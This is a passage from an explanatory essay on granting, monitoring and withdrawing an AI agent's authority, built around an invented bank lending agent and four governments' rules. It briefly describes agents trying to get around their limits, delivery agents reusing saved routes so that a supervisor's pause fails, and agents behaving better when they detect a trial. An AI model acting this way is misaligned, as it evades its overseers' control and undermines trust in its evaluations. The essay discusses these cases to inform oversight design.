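$$0.9 \times 3\% + 0.1 \times 23\% = 5\% \qquad\qquad 0.7 \times 3\% + 0.3 \times 23\% = 9\%$$

On 4,000 refusals a month, that is 360 mistakes instead of 200, although the agent treats each kind of applicant exactly as before.

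OMB's term "significant modification" covers both situations. It means a change to the AI or its context that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading. Agencies have to plan in advance how they will reassess a system after such a change.

### Continuous authorisation

A yearly review would leave the agent with too much authority for months after conditions changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, from November 2026, proposes adjusting authority whenever the evidence behind it changes. Its main idea is that a test result can remain valid and yet stop applying. Evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

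$$\text{Valid}(e,t) \land \text{Applicable}(e,X_t)$$

where *X<sub>t</sub>* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A trial from a year of low unemployment remains an accurate record of that year, but it may say little about lending in a recession.

In the lending case, the method would work like this:

1. The bank sets a ceiling, such as €5,000 per loan, that the agent can never exceed.
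2. It records which conditions each piece of evidence depends on, such as the model version and an unemployment rate below 6%.
3. A monitor reports that unemployment has reached 7%, so the trial no longer counts.
4. The claim that the agent can safely approve loans alone loses its support.
5. A policy written in advance lowers the limit to €1,000 and requires an officer's approval.

The paper tests the idea on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The agent's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy allowed it $10,000 in normal markets. When the market entered conditions that the earlier evaluation had not covered, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose practice trades. Its authority was restored when the market returned to normal. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect the agent's authority, as intended.

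Under a more tolerant policy, the same evidence lowered the limit only to $5,000, and real trading continued. So an organisation can use the method to see when to reconsider, but somebody still has to choose how cautious to be.

These tests confirm that the program follows its rules in one simulated setting, but not that traders using it would lose less money. The program also reacts only to conditions that someone has listed. If the bank had never recorded that its evidence depended on unemployment, the limit would have stayed at €5,000 in a recession. The paper also describes widening authority in stages and suggests that evidence for a promotion should come from sources the agent cannot control, but it does not test this.

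### When to withdraw authority

Some events, such as a serious error or an attempt by the agent to get around its limits, should stop the agent at once. Others should start a review. Among these, IMDA lists technical changes such as a model update, changes in the business or its environment, worse performance, and new legal requirements. The bank could add the departure of the accountable manager, since their successor has not yet accepted the risk.

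A rule for pausing an agent when its performance worsens needs a numerical threshold. Suppose a specialist spends 200 hours each month rechecking 400 of the agent's proposed refusals of employees. At the usual error rate of 3%, the specialist should find about 12 mistakes. If the bank pauses the agent whenever there are 19 or more, it will pause unnecessarily in about 3% of months when the error rate hasn't changed. It will catch a doubling of the error rate to 6% in the first month almost nine times out of ten, but it will miss a rise to 4.5% in that month more than half the time. A lower threshold would catch more of these rises but cause more unnecessary pauses.

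In *From Emergence to Reversibility*, Han and Boyle (2026) argue that stopping an agent should require less evidence than restarting it, and suggest separating the right to do each. At the bank, any officer on duty could pause the agent after seeing something alarming, and the head of lending would review the pause afterwards. Restarting would require new evidence and the agreement of someone independent. A mistaken restart would put the fault back into use, whereas an unnecessary one-day pause would delay about 100 small loans.

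This conflicts with the trading experiment, in which authority returned automatically. Automatic return seems reasonable when authority was withdrawn because of something outside the agent that the bank can measure directly, such as unemployment. After the agent has made a serious error, a week without incident does not show that anyone has fixed the cause.

Authority should also expire unless someone renews it. The lending agent's permission ends on 31 March 2027, so if the bank forgets about the agent, the result will be an inconvenience rather than a continuing risk. Renewal can easily become a formality, so the manager who renews the permission should have to list what has changed since the last trial and sign again.

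### Stopping work that is already under way

Pausing an agent or lowering its limit may come too late for decisions already waiting in a queue. If the agent approves a €4,000 loan at 10:00 and the bank lowers the agent's limit to €1,000 at 10:05, a payment program that runs at 11:00 may still pay out the €4,000.

Continuous authorisation numbers each version of the agent's authority so that outdated approvals can be rejected. Each approval carries the number in force when the agent gave it, say 41. Lowering the limit changes the current number to 42, and the payment program rejects anything marked 41 until someone authorises it again. In the trading test, the checking program rejected an outdated order before it reached the simulated broker. The check cannot recall an order that an outside broker has already accepted. Unless the check and the payment happen as one step, the agent's authority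 could also change between them and an outdated payment could still go through.

The bank also has to decide what it owes people whose applications are in progress. For example, a pause might leave 40 applications that the agent has not finished assessing, 25 offers that customers have not accepted and 15 agreed loans that the bank has not yet paid out. Officers can take over the 40 applications. They should check the 25 offers quickly, since some customers may be about to sign a lease. The bank should normally pay out the 15 loans, because withdrawing the agent's authority does not cancel promises the agent made for the bank while it had that authority.

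A pause can work as designed and still fail to stop the activity it was meant to stop. Han and Boyle imagine a group of delivery agents whose supervisor can close a region by withholding new routes. The agents later learn to save and reuse routes, so the next time the supervisor withholds new ones, deliveries into the closed region continue, although no agent has exceeded its role. A better control would require current permission for each region at the point of dispatch.

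They define a usable intervention *J* as one that keeps a specified harm rare while preserving necessary service:

$$\text{Risk}(J) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Service}(J) \ge u$$

Here *ε* is the highest acceptable chance of the harm and *u* is the lowest acceptable level of service. Switching everything off meets the first requirement but fails the second whenever some service has to continue. The paper is a research agenda with no experiments, but the bank can apply the idea by pausing the agent's lending on an ordinary day. The pause is in the wrong place if any new loan still goes out, perhaps because another agent saved a list of approved applicants, and it is too broad if customers cannot reach anyone about existing loans.

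### Fallback staff and fading skills

When the bank pauses the agent, officers have to take over its work. The agent handles 2,000 small loan applications a month, which would take officers about 1,000 hours, the work of roughly six full-time staff. If the remaining staff have time for only 20 of the 100 applications that arrive each day, the backlog grows by 80 a day and reaches 800 after two working weeks.

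The officers also have to remember how to do the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes away the practice people need to take over when it fails. Failures also tend to happen in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than normal. A very reliable system may require the most spending on training, because its operators almost never get to practise.

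IMDA also warns that agents take over the simple tasks on which new employees used to learn. An experienced officer may be able to rely on existing skills for a few years, but someone who joined after the agent was introduced may never have assessed an application alone. The framework recommends identifying the core skills of each job and giving people enough real work to maintain those skills.

The bank could have officers decide ten of the 100 small loans each day without seeing the agent's answer. This would take them about 100 hours a month. It would keep them in practice and give the bank a current estimate of how well they do without the agent, which it needs to decide whether the grant of authority still makes sense. Four times a year, the bank could give officers all of a day's small loans and see whether they cope.

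### What four governments require

Only the EU's rules would bind our invented bank, because the US and Canadian rules apply to federal bodies and Singapore's framework is guidance. All four still contain useful ideas about granting and withdrawing authority.

| Source | Status in December 2026 | Before use | After a change or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's agent framework | Voluntary; version 1.5 dates from May 2026, with an update in June | Assess the risk, limit the agent, assign responsibility, test, and start small | Review changes according to risk, and have a fallback for severe failures |
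| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Adopted, but the duties for credit assessment start on 2 December 2027 | Assess the effects on fundamental rights and arrange human oversight | Suspend a system that appears to present a risk, and notify the provider and regulator |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | In effect; the deadline for high-impact uses passed on 3 April 2026 | Test, assess the impact and have an official accept the risk in writing | Reassess after significant changes, and stop uses that do not comply |
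| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In effect since 2019; the government revised it in June 2025 | Publish an impact assessment that assigns one of four levels | Update the assessment when the system's function or scope changes |

Singapore's framework offers the most on agents specifically. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), the ministry's launch statement, presents it as guidance that leaves humans ultimately accountable. It recommends, for instance, that an agent's actions fail by default when the people who should approve them cannot be reached. A company that ignores this advice breaks no rule in the framework, though the law may still apply to what its agent does.

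The EU's rules will be binding, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed their start by 16 months for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products. Article 27 requires an impact assessment that describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may harm, who will oversee it and what happens if a risk materialises. Most private companies are exempt from this requirement, but lenders that assess people's creditworthiness are not.

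The Act also generally exempts systems already in use from its high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A bank that installs its agent before December 2027 may therefore have a reason to put off a major improvement.

Memorandum M-25-21 covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect, including on access to credit. It applies whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid it by requiring human sign-off. Pilots of limited size and duration are exempt from the minimum safeguards if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and, where possible, people can opt out. A pilot exposes fewer people to harm, but the agency also knows least about the system at that stage. The chief AI officer can also waive individual safeguards in writing, and must recertify each waiver every year. The Federation of American Scientists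 describes the memorandum as more flexible than the one it replaced.

Compliance has been uneven. In April 2026, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or returned them to development. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring and independent review as incomplete. Five departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had neither published an update nor replied.

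Some agencies have exempted AI systems from safeguards by reclassifying them as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two uses. One was Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant, so the new label may well be right in that case. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. The people who classify a system often want to keep using it, so somebody else should check these decisions.

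Canada's directive ties human involvement to the result of the assessment. At the two lower levels, a system may decide by itself. At the two higher levels, a person must make the final decision, and the department needs a backup plan in case the system is unavailable. This rule is clearer than a general duty of oversight, though the person's decision may still be a formality.

### Three views on how much authority to give

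Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli would rule out agents that can write and run their own code without human constraints. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), they argue that the risks to people grow as people give up more control, and they place these agents at the far end of that scale. Nobody can test such an agent on actions that nobody has imagined, and one early mistake can affect every later step. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

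This argument is persuasive where a mistake could be catastrophic or where nobody can enforce a limit. But it is of little use to the bank, because an agent that approves small loans within an enforced limit is far from fully autonomous. The proposed alternative, keeping people in control, also depends on people noticing mistakes, which Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do.

A second approach gives an agent less authority as the possible harm increases. An organisation can use it from the first day, before the agent has any record, and it saves people's attention for the cases that need it. Dayos, a Singapore software company, scored its internal IT requests by the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. According to IMDA, the agent now handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's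 approval before the agent acts, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

Such a scheme depends on accurate classifications. Dayos classifies password resets as low in severity and fully reversible, but if an impostor requests one, a second reset will not undo what the impostor has read. Users confirm that the agent has solved their problem, so here the impostor would give the confirmation. The company audits a sample of these requests every two weeks, which may be too late. A lender can make a similar mistake by judging risk only by the size of the loan. A €1,000 loan is a small risk to the bank, but the applicant may need it to keep a flat.

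The third view is that agents should earn authority through measured performance, much as new employees do. This treats human and machine errors alike, so the bank would not refuse an extra 80 qualified applicants a month just to keep officers in charge. An agent's authority can grow or shrink with its results.

Rare disasters leave no record until they happen. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes a disaster in no more than one case in a million, the bank would need three million trials without a disaster. At 10,000 applications a month, that would take 25 years, and the supplier would replace the model many times before then. A good record is also weaker evidence if the agent can tell a trial from real work and behaves better during the trial.

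The bank can cap the agent's authority according to the possible harm, and use measured performance to decide how much authority the agent gets within that cap. Good performance should not raise the cap automatically. Several years of deciding €5,000 loans without error would not show that the agent can judge mortgages, where the sums are larger, the documents are different and a mistake can lead to someone losing their home. If the bank wants the agent to handle mortgages, it should grant that authority separately, starting with another silent trial.
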